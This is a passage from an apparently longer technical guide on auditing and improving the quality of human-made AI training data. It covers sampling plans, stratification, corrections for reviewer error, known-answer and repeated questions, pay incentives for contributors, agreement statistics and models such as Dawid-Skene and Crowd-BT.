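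Errors cluster by contributor, but published plans, including those in BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, assume that errors occur randomly and independently. For example, a batch of 10,000 items might come from 100 contributors who each wrote 100. If 96 of them get 1% of their items wrong, and the other four get half wrong because they have misunderstood the task or are cheating, the overall error rate is about 3%, and those four people made about two-thirds of the errors.

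A random audit of individual items still estimates the 3% error rate correctly, however the errors are arranged, because every item is equally likely to be selected. But under the 98-item plan, the batch has an 83% chance of passing. Reviewers would read about one item per contributor on average, and none from more than a third of them, so the developer would probably accept 200 bad items without learning that four people had written them.

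Reading a few contributors' work in full is worse. If reviewers picked five contributors at random and read all 500 of their items, they would have an 81% chance of missing all of the four. They would then report an error rate of about 1%, which would look precise because the sample has 500 items, even though those items come from only five people. Resampling whole contributors instead of single items gives a fairer confidence interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of human and AI reviews of scientific papers, resampled whole papers in the same way because comments on the same paper are related. It drew 82 papers at random from its 82, allowing repeats, recalculated the result, and did this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval.

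Stratifying the sample is a better remedy. The developer divides the batch into groups, such as contributors, domains or task types, and draws a random sample from each. In the example, reviewing four items from each contributor takes 400 reviews. A contributor who gets half their items wrong has a 69% chance of at least two errors in those four, compared with less than 0.1% for one with a 1% error rate. Reviewers can then read 20 more items from anyone with at least two errors. Four items are too few to distinguish a 5% error rate from a 10% one. Judging one contributor's preference labels takes far more items, because careful people also disagree about those labels.

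Stratifying by domain helps when some subjects are harder than others. Suppose reviewers can read 400 items from a batch with these groups:

| Domain | Share of batch | True error rate | Items read if the sample is proportional | Items read if medicine gets half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General writing | 70% | 2% | 280 | 100 |
| Law | 20% | 5% | 80 | 100 |
| Medicine | 10% | 20% | 40 | 200 |

The true overall error rate is 4.4%. A proportional sample estimates it to within about 1.9 points, barely better than the 2.0 points of an ordinary random sample, so overall precision is a poor reason to stratify. Stratifying is more useful for measuring the error rate in medicine, because the developer can choose to review more medical items. If 8 of 40 medical items are wrong, the interval for that rate runs from 9% to 36%. If 40 of 200 are wrong, it runs from 15% to 26%, and the margin on the overall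 rate widens only to about 2.2 points.

But the developer can't simply pool the results of an uneven sample. With half the reviews in medicine, reviewers would find about 47 errors in 400 items, or 12%. The overall estimate has to weight each group's error rate by its share of the batch:

overall error rate = 0.7 × 2% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 4.4%

Groups can also become too small. A hundred contributors, three domains and two task types make 600 combinations, which is more than the number of reviews. A simpler method is to sort the batch by contributor, then by domain and task type, and read every 25th item from a random starting point. This spreads the sample across the groups, but leaves too few reviews in each to estimate them separately.

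### Rare but serious errors

If one item in 1,000 recommends a dangerous dose, a project with 100,000 items contains about 100 such items. An audit of 456 items has a 63% chance of finding none of them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers must read about 3,000 items. At two hours per item, that takes 6,000 hours, a tenth of the review budget in the earlier example. On average, they would find about 3 of the 100 and leave the rest in the data.

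An acceptance plan that counts every error equally makes this worse, because a batch with one lethal recommendation in its sample can pass when a batch with five clumsy sentences fails. The developer should define serious errors in advance and set a separate limit of zero for them, so that finding even one triggers a search for similar items. Even then, a random audit can only measure how common dangerous errors are. To find most of them, reviewers need to search the items most likely to contain them.

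### Mistakes by the reviewer

The calculations above assume that reviewers are always right, but even experts can miss many errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a set of exceptionally difficult mathematics problems for testing AI, some of which take a researcher days to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review later flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected edition of June 2026 addressed errors in 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Few contributors write anything this hard, so the 42% figure doesn't indicate how many errors to expect in ordinary projects.

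TACRED may be another example. Before release, its creators inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%. The exact 95% confidence interval is 4% to 10%, well below the 23.9% that the full inspection found. Sampling error can hardly explain such a gap, although *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* presents the case as an argument for larger samples. Either the original reviewers missed errors or the later team used a stricter standard, and a larger sample would have narrowed the interval without correcting the estimate.

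The false rejections that waste good work when reviewers read everything also inflate the error rate in an audit. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of good items, in a batch with a 5% error rate. The audit reports

0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 5% = 4.5% + 4.75% = 9.25%

which is almost double the truth. The same reviewer would ruin the 98-item acceptance plan. A batch with a 2% error rate would look like a 6.7% batch and fail 79% of the time instead of 5%.

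If the developer knows the reviewer's catch rate and false-rejection rate, a formula from epidemiology, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, recovers the true error rate:

true error rate = (reported rate − false-rejection rate) / (catch rate − false-rejection rate)

Here that is (9.25% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 5%. The correction can be small. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used it to estimate how many add-ons for AI agents have security vulnerabilities. The classifier flagged 26.1%. On 200 add-ons of known status, it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the safe ones. These mistakes nearly cancelled out, so the corrected figure was 26.5%.

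To use the formula, a developer has to mix items whose status is already settled, for instance by a panel of specialists, into the reviewer's queue so that they get the same attention as the rest. The reviewer's two rates must also hold for the whole batch. A lawyer who reliably catches wrong citations may overlook missing arguments, so a catch rate measured on citations would be too high for legal work in general. The rates must also be measured on the same kind of item that the audit counts. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tested an automated grader on conversations with transaction agents, warns against combining a catch rate for patterns of error with a flag rate for single turns. For rubrics, a catch rate measured on single criteria won't correct an audit that counts whole rubrics as right or wrong.

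At low error rates, the corrected error rate depends heavily on the false-rejection rate. In the example, the corrected rate is 8.2% if the reviewer rejects 2% of good items, but 1.5% if the reviewer rejects 8%. Lowering the catch rate from 90% to 80% only moves the corrected rate from 5% to 5.7%. A test on 100 good items with 5 false rejections is consistent with both a 2% and an 8% false-rejection rate. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) makes the general point that this uncertainty remains however large the main sample grows. Measuring a 5% false-rejection rate to within 2 points takes about 456 good items, as many as the audit itself.

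The formula also fails at the extremes. It gives a negative answer when the reported rate is lower than the false-rejection rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes. In one batch in *Catching One in Five*, the grader flagged nothing although people confirmed 23 defects, and no correction can recover the missed defects from a count of zero. If a reviewer approves everything, the developer should test the reviewer before concluding that the batch is good.

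If reviewers in a stratified audit are better at some subjects than others, the developer should correct each group's estimated error rate separately for reviewer mistakes, then average the rates, weighting each group by its share of the batch. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) tests estimators that both reweight groups of people and correct for errors in the antibody test.

A safeguard that takes less time is to have a second reviewer read only the items that the first rejected. In an audit of 456 items, the reviewer in the example rejects about 42, of which 22 are good. Rereading all the rejected items takes 84 hours. If the second reviewer has the same catch rate and false-rejection rate, and the developer counts only items that both reject, the reported error rate falls from 9.25% to 4.3%, much closer to the true 5%. This works only if the second reviewer doesn't see the first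 verdict or share the first reviewer's misconceptions.

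## Hidden known-answer questions and repeated items

A reviewer who disagrees with one preference label can't tell whether the contributor was careless or simply prefers the other answer. A hundred labels from the same person are better evidence of how careful they were, because someone who reads both answers should agree with a careful reader more often than chance. The developer can therefore judge the contributor rather than each label, and decide whose work to keep, recheck or discard.

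Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe each contributor by a single number, η, the share of items the person labels with full attention. The contributor guesses on the rest, picking either answer with equal probability. (Earlier, η stood for the noise rate, but here a higher η is better.) Someone with an η of 0.8 who labels 1,000 pairs reads 800 carefully and guesses on the other 200.

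The developer can't observe η directly or infer it from the finished model. Training mixes the labels of many contributors, often with AI-generated data, so nobody can trace a model's poor performance back to one person's random labels.

### Comparing a contributor with an expert

The usual approach is to have an expert label some of the same pairs, ideally without seeing the contributor's choices. For a given pair, let p be the probability that an attentive contributor picks answer A, and let q be the probability that the expert does. They agree if both pick A or both pick B:

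pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

A guess agrees with the expert half the time, whatever the expert thinks. Weight the two cases by η and 1 − η, and write c for the average of 4(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2) over all the pairs. The result is

rate of agreement with the expert = (1 + cη) / 2

The number c measures how clear-cut the pairs are. It is close to 1 if nearly everyone, including the expert, would pick the same answer, and 0 if people would split evenly. For the warfarin pair with a 73% preference for A, c is about 0.21, so a fully attentive contributor would agree with an equally uncertain expert 61% of the time.

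In many real pairs, the two answers are close in quality. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared a trained in-house group with outside contributors on 209 pairs and let both groups declare a tie. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, so most of their disagreements were about whether either answer was better. If the interface had forced a choice, annotators would have had to guess on many of those pairs.

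Suppose the developer wants to tell a contributor who attends to everything from one who attends to 80% of items, with a 5% chance of error each way. Suppose also that c is 0.3, as it would be if every pair split attentive people 77 to 23. The expert will agree with the first contributor on 65% of pairs and with the second on 62%. The number of checks required is roughly

n = 1.645² × (√(0.65 × 0.35) + √(0.62 × 0.38))² / (0.65 − 0.62)²

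where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of the normal curve. The answer is about 2,800 checks for a single contributor. If contributors produce 1,000 labels a week, as in an example from Liu and colleagues, the expert would have to check every label for almost three weeks.

The problem is partly that the expert's own choice on a close pair is somewhat arbitrary. If the developer knew which answer most people preferred on every pair, the same test would take about 680 checks. Liu and colleagues calculated a limit for an even more favourable case, in which the inspector knows the exact value of p for each pair and uses the best possible statistical test. They used reward models or recorded ratings to estimate p for four public datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, even such an inspector would need roughly 100 to 500 labels per contributor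 to reach a reasonably reliable verdict. Skywork, the fourth dataset, required far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner.

So even the best case would use between a tenth and half of each contributor's weekly output. Liu and colleagues point out that a developer who could afford that could pay the experts to do the labelling.

### Showing the same pair twice

Liu and colleagues propose that the developer put some pairs into a contributor's queue a second time and count how often the person makes the same choice. This takes no expert time, and a contributor with unusual but consistent preferences can still score well.

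Attentive people sometimes change their minds. If they do so with probability δ/2, they repeat their choice with probability 1 − δ/2, while a guess matches the earlier choice half the time. Together these give

rate of self-agreement = η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

This is the formula for agreement with an expert, with 1 − δ in place of c. If δ is 0.1, a contributor who attends to every item repeats 95% of choices, and one who attends to 80% of items repeats 86%. The gap is nine points instead of three, and the same calculation gives about 110 repeats instead of 2,800 expert checks. The developer could show 110 pairs twice and pass anyone with at most nine mismatches. On 1,000 labels a week, the repeats add 11% to the labelling bill.

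The saving depends on δ, and Liu and colleagues assumed its value. Their payment simulations set it at 0.02 and tried values up to 0.20, which would mean that attentive people repeat at least 90% of their choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured a much lower rate. Ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. If they were attentive throughout, δ was 0.64, and the test would need about 1,900 repeats. Some mismatches may have been carelessness, and the sample is small, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 78% even if the choices were independent. Still, an assumed δ of 0.1 looks low for questions of personal taste.

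There is also a reason to expect less self-agreement on close pairs. The formula for agreement with an expert treats an attentive choice as a random draw from the population's opinions. If each person made a fresh draw for every choice, people would agree with themselves no more often than with an expert who draws from the same opinions, and repeated items would have no advantage. The method works to the extent that people differ from one another but hold steady views.

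One remedy is to repeat only the pairs on which the contributor claimed a strong preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found low consistency among choices marked "slightly better" and used only those marked "much better" to test its reward models. But a careless contributor can click "much better" as easily as any other option.

An annotator can change their mind about a repeated item without being careless. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases in which the same person scored identical content more than once. One annotator gave 63 and then 85 to an AI's agreement with the claim that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person. The paper interprets this annotator as engaging with the question but having no settled view on whether an AI should endorse political positions. It also looked at people who scored the same request differently when it was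 reworded, so a developer who rewords a repeated item to disguise it may measure the effect of the wording.

The main objection to repeated items is that a contributor can be consistent without being careful. Someone who always picks the longer answer agrees with himself 100% of the time and outscores an attentive colleague who does so 95% of the time. He also does more damage than someone who guesses, because his errors all train the reward model to favour length. A contributor who has misread the guidelines can be just as consistent. Swapping the positions of the two answers on the second showing will expose someone who always clicks on the left, but not someone who consistently chooses by length or by a misread guideline.

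A very high score on repeated items may even be suspicious. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert reader and three families of language models divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the story. When the expert repeated the work months later, the cuts fell in much the same places but the labels changed. The models showed no such consistent pattern. Shvets proposes that work presented as human looks like a model's if its labels are as stable as its boundaries. Because the study had only one expert reader and three myths, a result like this justifies looking more closely at a contributor but not dismissing them.

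Repeated items also work only for short tasks. A developer can ask a lawyer to compare the same two answers again, but not to write a document that takes six hours twice. Even if the lawyer agreed, two good documents would differ in too many ways to measure consistency by counting matches.

### Questions with known answers

Known-answer questions, which the industry often calls gold or golden questions, can catch a contributor who always picks the longer response. The developer mixes unmarked pairs with known correct choices into the normal queue and makes sure the shorter response is correct in half of them. A contributor who chooses by length then scores 50%, the same as guessing.

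In the formula for agreement with an expert, c is close to 1 for these pairs. If attentive contributors get 2% of them wrong, someone who attends to only 80% of items will get about 88% right. A test of 65 questions that allows three errors can then distinguish the two kinds of contributor, with less than a 5% chance of misclassifying either. The developer pays an expert once to establish the answers and can use them to test many contributors.

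Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, use a reward model to find suitable pairs. They turn its scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula and measure certainty as

certainty = 2 × |probability that A wins − 1/2|

A 73% preference for one answer gives a certainty of 0.46, and a 95% preference gives 0.90. The software ranks all the pairs by certainty and keeps the highest as candidates, from which human experts can choose the final set.

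To test the method, Liu and colleagues compared a reward model's choices with the recorded labels in six public datasets, one of which GPT-4 had labelled. For the 10% of pairs where the reward model was most certain, it matched more than 90% of the labels in most of the datasets. Two other reward models gave similar results. This level of agreement is high enough for making a shortlist of questions but too low for an answer key. If 5% of the key were wrong, an attentive contributor would fail the 65-question test above about two times in three.

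Liu and colleagues set two criteria for a good test question. It needs a clear answer, because a question that competent people disagree on measures taste. It must also have the same format as normal work, because contributors can learn to recognise test items. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) reports this risk, especially when the pool of test items is small.

They then ran an experiment with 90 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Each person read nine pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF and picked the safer answer in each. Two of the nine pairs were test questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the test questions were ordinary pairs for which the reward model's prediction was highly certain. The other 45 saw the same pairs with an added sentence telling them which answer to select, a common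 attention check in surveys. The remaining seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so Liu and colleagues could measure people's accuracy on those too.

| Type of test question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both test questions correct | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair with a known answer | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pair with an instruction to pick a certain response | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

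Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking questions are better at identifying careful people. The results support this only weakly. The two gaps differ by 4.1 points, and with so few people the margin of error on that difference is at least ten points either way. Two questions also make a very short test, so someone who guessed throughout would pass a quarter of the time, and someone who attended to 80% of the items would pass about four times in five.

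A better argument against the instructed questions is that they show only whether a person read the instruction, so someone who skims the answers can still pass. A careful person may also fail them. Liu and colleagues chose the required response at random, so participants sometimes had to select the more harmful answer. A participant who kept to the main task and picked the safer one would have lost the bonus.

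Developers can also use known-answer questions to give contributors feedback, according to the survey on task assignment. This may correct a contributor's misreading of a guideline after a few items instead of a few hundred. Once a contributor has seen the explanation for a question, the developer can no longer use that question to test them.

### What easy questions leave untested

Choosing known-answer questions by a reward model's certainty is a problem for expert work because it favors questions the model can already answer, whereas a developer hires a pharmacist for the questions it can't. A pair in which one answer recommends a dangerous drug and the other politely refuses will show whether the pharmacist is paying attention, but not whether she knows how warfarin interacts with an unusual antibiotic.

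The next table gives the expected scores of five imaginary contributors on each check. It uses the earlier values, with c at 0.3, δ at 0.1 and a 2% slip rate on easy questions, and assumes that the longer answer is better half the time. The last contributor reads everything but firmly holds mistaken views that reverse his choice on the hardest 20% of pairs.

| Contributor | Agreement with an expert | Self-agreement | Easy known-answer questions |
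|---|---|---|---|
| Attends to everything | 65% | 95% | 98% |
| Attends to 80% of items | 62% | 86% | 88% |
| Always guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Attentive but mistaken on the hardest 20% | 59% | 95% | 98% |

The mistaken contributor scores the same as the best one on repeated items and easy questions. Only comparing his answers with an expert's reveals his errors, and doing so reliably would take about 700 checks. A developer who relies on easy questions may therefore be able to tell who was paying attention but not who was competent.

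Harder test questions need a source other than the reward model. Specialists can determine the answers to difficult items in advance. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) also describes having experts validate selected answers as the work comes in. A developer could therefore turn items from the random audit into test questions whenever the reviewers are sure of the answer.

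Another method makes new questions by altering work that people have already annotated, using manual audits to decide which alterations to use. Liu and colleagues trace it to a 2011 paper on "programmatic gold". A developer could take an answer about warfarin that a panel of pharmacists had approved, remove the bleeding warning or change a dose, and pair the damaged version with the original. The developer then knows the right answer, and a contributor needs some knowledge of pharmacology to find it. But this only tests whether contributors catch the mistakes that somebody thought to introduce.

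Hard questions should also cover each subject in proportion to its importance, and the developer should report the scores for each subject separately. A pharmacist who gets 95% on general medicines and 60% on blood thinners has a respectable average but shouldn't label questions about warfarin. Spreading the test over the whole project also helps, because attention can fade, as it did among the Setswana contributors in later batches, and a test given only at the start would miss this.

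For demonstrations and rubrics, the main obstacle is the time required. A test of 65 six-hour tasks would take 390 hours, or almost ten weeks of full-time work. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* notes that research on assigning known-answer questions has mainly covered multiple-choice tasks, and that some of the solutions don't carry over to other kinds. A developer might hide two or three tasks with checkable results in an expert's queue, but so few would catch only gross failures.

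### Paying for good scores

Tying pay to a test encourages contributors to do better, but also to do no more than the test requires. Liu and colleagues cite a 2011 finding that positive incentives tied to known-answer questions made crowd workers more accurate. Their own Prolific experiment can't confirm this because every participant could earn a bonus.

The simplest bonus is pass-or-fail, in which the contributor gets a fixed extra sum for reaching a certain score. Both 2025 papers analyse it with a principal-agent model, economists' standard way to describe an employer who can't see how hard an employee works. In this model, the developer announces the rules, and the contributor then chooses the η that best balances expected pay against effort.

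Suppose the test has 100 questions and the bonus requires 90 correct answers. With a 2% slip rate, a contributor who attends to every question expects to get 98 right and is practically certain of the bonus. If he attends to only 92% of them, he still has a 96% chance. A longer test lets him attend to a smaller share, because luck matters less and he needs a smaller safety margin. If the bonus requires 900 correct answers out of 1,000, he can attend to about 86% of the questions and have the same chance of being paid. As the test grows, the share he needs to attend to falls toward 83%, the level at which his average score is exactly 90%.

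This is why a contributor who responds to the threshold weakens the test. In ordinary statistics, the person being tested doesn't react. If he stayed a fixed distance above the threshold, the chance of failing him by bad luck would shrink exponentially with the number of questions, n, and going from 100 questions to 400 would cut a 5% chance to about 1 in 1,000. Liu and colleagues prove that once he reacts, the chance shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so the same increase cuts it by only a little more than half.

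The developer should therefore set the pass mark close to the score it wants, since contributors who understand the rules will settle just above it. A reliable answer key then matters more, because attentive contributors could fail after a few chance mistakes or because of errors in the key.

Linear payment pays a little more for each correct answer. One unlucky question can lose a contributor the whole bonus under a pass-or-fail scheme, but only a small part of it under a linear one. This helps the developer because most contributors dislike pay that depends on luck and have to be offered more on average to accept it. *How Humans Help LLMs* measures how much worse off the developer is than if it could observe η directly. With linear pay, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so four times as many test items cut it to a quarter. Under the pass-or-fail scheme, the same increase cuts it only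 to a little under half.

Linear pay gives the developer less control over how carefully contributors work, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge in the paper on golden questions. With a pass mark, the developer can predict that people will settle slightly above it. With linear pay, the result depends on how much each person values money and dislikes effort. Suppose the developer pays $4 for every correct answer above 50 on the 100-question test, so that someone who guesses earns nothing extra on average. A contributor whose attention drops from 100% to 86% of items loses about $27 of a $192 bonus. He may accept that loss if it saves him several hours of work.

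The choice of check matters at least as much as the form of payment. Under linear pay, the amount per point has to rise as the check becomes less informative and c falls, roughly in proportion to 1/c. A bonus for agreeing with an expert on pairs where c is 0.3 would have to pay three times as much per point as one based on questions where c is 0.9, and far more of it would depend on luck.

Paying contributors for agreeing with themselves on repeated items seems riskier still, although Liu and colleagues recommend it. In their model, the contributor chooses only how often to be attentive. A real contributor could also follow a simple rule, such as always picking the longer answer, and earn the full bonus with almost no effort. If a developer uses repeated items, it would be safer to have inconsistent answers trigger a review than to tie pay to consistency.

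The comparison between pass-or-fail and linear pay is based on proofs and on simulations with assumed values for how people weigh pay against effort. Neither paper tested it on real contributors. Since a developer rarely knows those values, *How Humans Help LLMs* suggests trying a few payment schemes in successive rounds and keeping the one that works best. This assumes that contributors respond the same way in each round, and a six-week contract with weekly batches leaves time for only a few trials.

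There is also a case for paying experts to admit when they don't know an answer. Liu and colleagues mention a 2016 payment system that uses known-answer questions to encourage workers to skip questions they aren't confident about. If a pharmacist skips the question about the unusual antibiotic, the developer can send it to someone who knows the answer.

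## Giving the same item to several people

Known-answer questions need an answer key, which most preference labels don't have. A developer can still give the same pair of answers to several contributors and compare their choices. Comparing choices shows how consistently the group labels, and taking a vote cancels some individual mistakes. These methods are much less useful for finding out whether the group as a whole is right.

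### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two people give the same label. Some of it is luck, since two people who click A or B at random agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, subtracts the luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each person uses each label. If one contributor picks A on 70% of pairs and the other on 50%, they would agree by chance on 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 50% of them. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same formula but calculates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels. Here A makes up 60% of the pool, so chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. With raw agreement of 73%, kappa is 0.46 and alpha is 0.44.

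The choice between them depends mostly on who labelled what. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* recommends Cohen's kappa for two people, Fleiss' kappa for three or more people who all label every item, and alpha when different people label different items. Most large data projects need alpha, because no one person labels every item.

A low kappa doesn't always mean poor work. Suppose two contributors mark answers as safe or dangerous, each is right 90% of the time, and 95% of the answers are safe. They agree on 82% of answers, but kappa is only 0.25, because two people who mostly click "safe" would often agree by chance. If half the answers were dangerous, they would still agree on 82%, but kappa would be 0.64. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) argues for this and other reasons that high chance-adjusted agreement is neither necessary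 nor sufficient for good labels. Preference labels avoid this problem if software shuffles the order of the answers, so that A and B win equally often. Kappa is then twice the raw agreement minus one.

### From agreement to accuracy

Take two contributors who agree on 73% of such balanced pairs, for a kappa of 0.46. If every pair has a right answer, each person picks it with probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

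a² + (1 − a)² = 0.73

The solution is an a of about 0.84, so each contributor is right 84% of the time. If three such people vote, the majority is right when at least two of them are:

0.84³ + 3 × 0.84² × 0.16 = 0.93

A vote of five would be right 97% of the time.

These figures assume that every pair is equally hard. But contributors would also agree 73% of the time if they all got 46% of the pairs right and guessed on the other 54%. A vote of three would then be right on 73% of pairs, the same as one person, because a majority of guesses is no more accurate than a single guess. Three labels per pair aren't enough to tell these two situations apart, since about 60% of votes would be unanimous in both. Four labels are enough, because votes would split two against two on about 11% of pairs if all pairs were equally hard, and on about 20% if contributors were guessing on 54% of them.

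Small samples add more uncertainty. If the 73% comes from 100 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 82%, which puts kappa between 0.3 and 0.6. Passonneau and Carpenter note that people rarely calculate such intervals, although many projects judge their labels acceptable if kappa clears a fixed threshold.

### When contributors make the same mistakes

Two people who make the same mistake agree with each other. Suppose that on 10% of pairs, every contributor wrongly prefers a long, confident answer, and that their errors on the other pairs are independent. The next table compares this group with one whose contributors are individually just as accurate but whose errors are all independent.

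| | All errors independent | Same error on 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each contributor | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement between two contributors | 73% | 89% |
| Kappa | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy of a three-person vote | 93% | 89% |
| Accuracy of a very large vote | nearly 100% | 90% |

The group with the shared weakness has a much higher kappa but produces worse labels. Adding voters doesn't help either, because they all choose the same wrong answers. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a real project to mark names in text, where annotators tended to miss the same difficult names, so their agreement overstated their accuracy.

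Guidelines can create shared errors too. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* recounts how UCLA researchers sorted television programmes by violence and worked hard to get their annotators to agree. They succeeded, but the annotators put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A guideline to prefer whichever answer has more bullet points would have much the same effect on preference labels.

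Reviewers who read only the contested pairs will miss such errors, so the random audit has to include unanimous pairs. It also helps to compare how often the majority picks the longer answer with how often a few careful experts do.

### Estimating who is reliable

A simple vote counts a careful contributor and a careless one equally. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. The paper deals with medical records, where several doctors may record different things about the same patient. The method starts with a guess at the right answers, uses it to estimate how accurate each person is, and then uses those estimates to improve the guess.

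For example, Ana, Ben and Carl each label the same 100 pairs of answers. In every pair, one answer is safe for someone on warfarin and the other is not. All three agree on 45 pairs. Carl is outvoted on 21, Ben on another 21, and Ana on 13.

1. It treats the majority choice as correct. Ana is with the majority on 87 pairs, and Ben and Carl on 79 each, so their estimated accuracies are 87%, 79% and 79%.
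2. It calculates how likely each majority is to be right. Where Ben and Carl outvote Ana, the labels have a probability of 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.13 = 0.081 if the majority is right, and 0.21 × 0.21 × 0.87 = 0.038 if Ana is. The majority's chance of being right is 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.038), or 68%.
3. It estimates the accuracies again, counting fractions. Each of those 13 pairs now earns Ben and Carl 0.68 of a correct answer and Ana 0.32. Ben and Carl drop to 74%, and Ana to 85%.
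4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

| Who is outvoted | Pairs | Chance the majority is right, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 7 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45 | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Carl | 21 | 87% | 85% | 87% | 90% |
| Ben | 21 | 87% | 85% | 87% | 90% |
| Ana | 13 | 68% | 59% | 49% | 38% |

In round 7 the algorithm starts to favor Ana's answer when the other two both disagree with her. Its final accuracy estimates are 90% for her and 70% for each of the others. These are correct, because the counts in the table are what people with those accuracies would produce on average. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as slow but sure, which fits this example.

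Accuracy rises only slightly, from 87% with a simple vote to 90%. The probabilities are more useful than the labels because they identify the 13 pairs that most need a reviewer. If a reviewer settled those correctly, accuracy would reach about 95%.

The example uses one accuracy figure per person, which is enough when the order of the answers is random. The full method estimates how common each label is and, for each person, a separate error rate for each true label, in a table called a confusion matrix. It can therefore allow for a contributor who never misses a dangerous answer but marks many safe ones as dangerous. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two of three annotators choose a category that applies to only 20% of items, while the third, who rarely misses that category, chooses the other one. Under the model, the majority's choice has an 11% chance of being right. Passonneau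 and Carpenter also used the method on crowdsourced labels for the meanings of words. They collected up to 25 labels per item, for less than half the cost of the conventional approach with trained annotators.

All this depends on people's errors being independent once the true label is fixed, an assumption that *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) sets out. Suppose Ben and Carl are still right 70% of the time but now follow the same rule, so their answers always match. The algorithm then estimates that both are 100% accurate. Ana, who is right 90% of the time, matches them on 66% of pairs, so her estimated accuracy is 66%. Only 70% of the final labels are correct, but the algorithm gives every one of them a probability of 100%.

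### A reliability score for comparisons

Dawid and Skene's method treats each pair separately, but comparisons contain extra information when the same answer appears in several pairs. If A beats B and B beats C, a contributor who prefers C to A may have made a mistake. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, use this in a model called Crowd-BT. Its formula is the earlier one for flipped labels, except that each contributor has a separate reliability, r, which is one minus that person's noise rate. If p is the Bradley-Terry probability that A is better than B, then

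P(contributor picks A) = r × p + (1 − r)(1 − p)

A contributor with an r of 0.5 picks A 50% of the time whatever the answers are, so their labels have no effect on the scores. For the warfarin pair, where p is 73%, a contributor with an r of 0 picks A 27% of the time, so their vote for B counts as evidence for A. This is useful if a contributor has misread the instructions and chosen the worse answer throughout.

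To fit the model, the software again alternates between finding the best scores with the reliabilities held fixed and finding the best reliabilities with the scores held fixed. An answer that won every comparison would get an infinite score, so Chen and colleagues add an imaginary answer that wins once and loses once against each real one. They start the fitting by assuming that everyone is perfectly reliable, which works as long as most people do better than guessing.

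They tested this by simulating 100 contributors who compared 400 pairs drawn from 100 objects, with ten labels per pair. The table gives the share of all object pairs that each method ranked in the right order.

| Average reliability | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, everyone starts as perfect | Crowd-BT, starting from five known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.67 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
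| 0.50 | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.33 | 17% | 11% | 90% |

In the last row, most contributors choose the wrong answer, and Crowd-BT ranks the objects almost backwards. Testing each contributor on five pairs with known answers fixes this. Chen and colleagues suggest that a developer without an expert could instead use pairs on which at least 90% of more than ten people agree. That is risky for preference labels, because a shared liking for long answers would produce many such pairs.

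The gain was smaller on real data. Chen and colleagues asked 624 people which of two texts was harder to read and collected 12,728 comparisons of 491 documents. At the same setting, Crowd-BT ranked 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for ordinary Bradley-Terry. Taking a majority vote on each pair first, which discards the minority votes, lowered the result to 66.9%.

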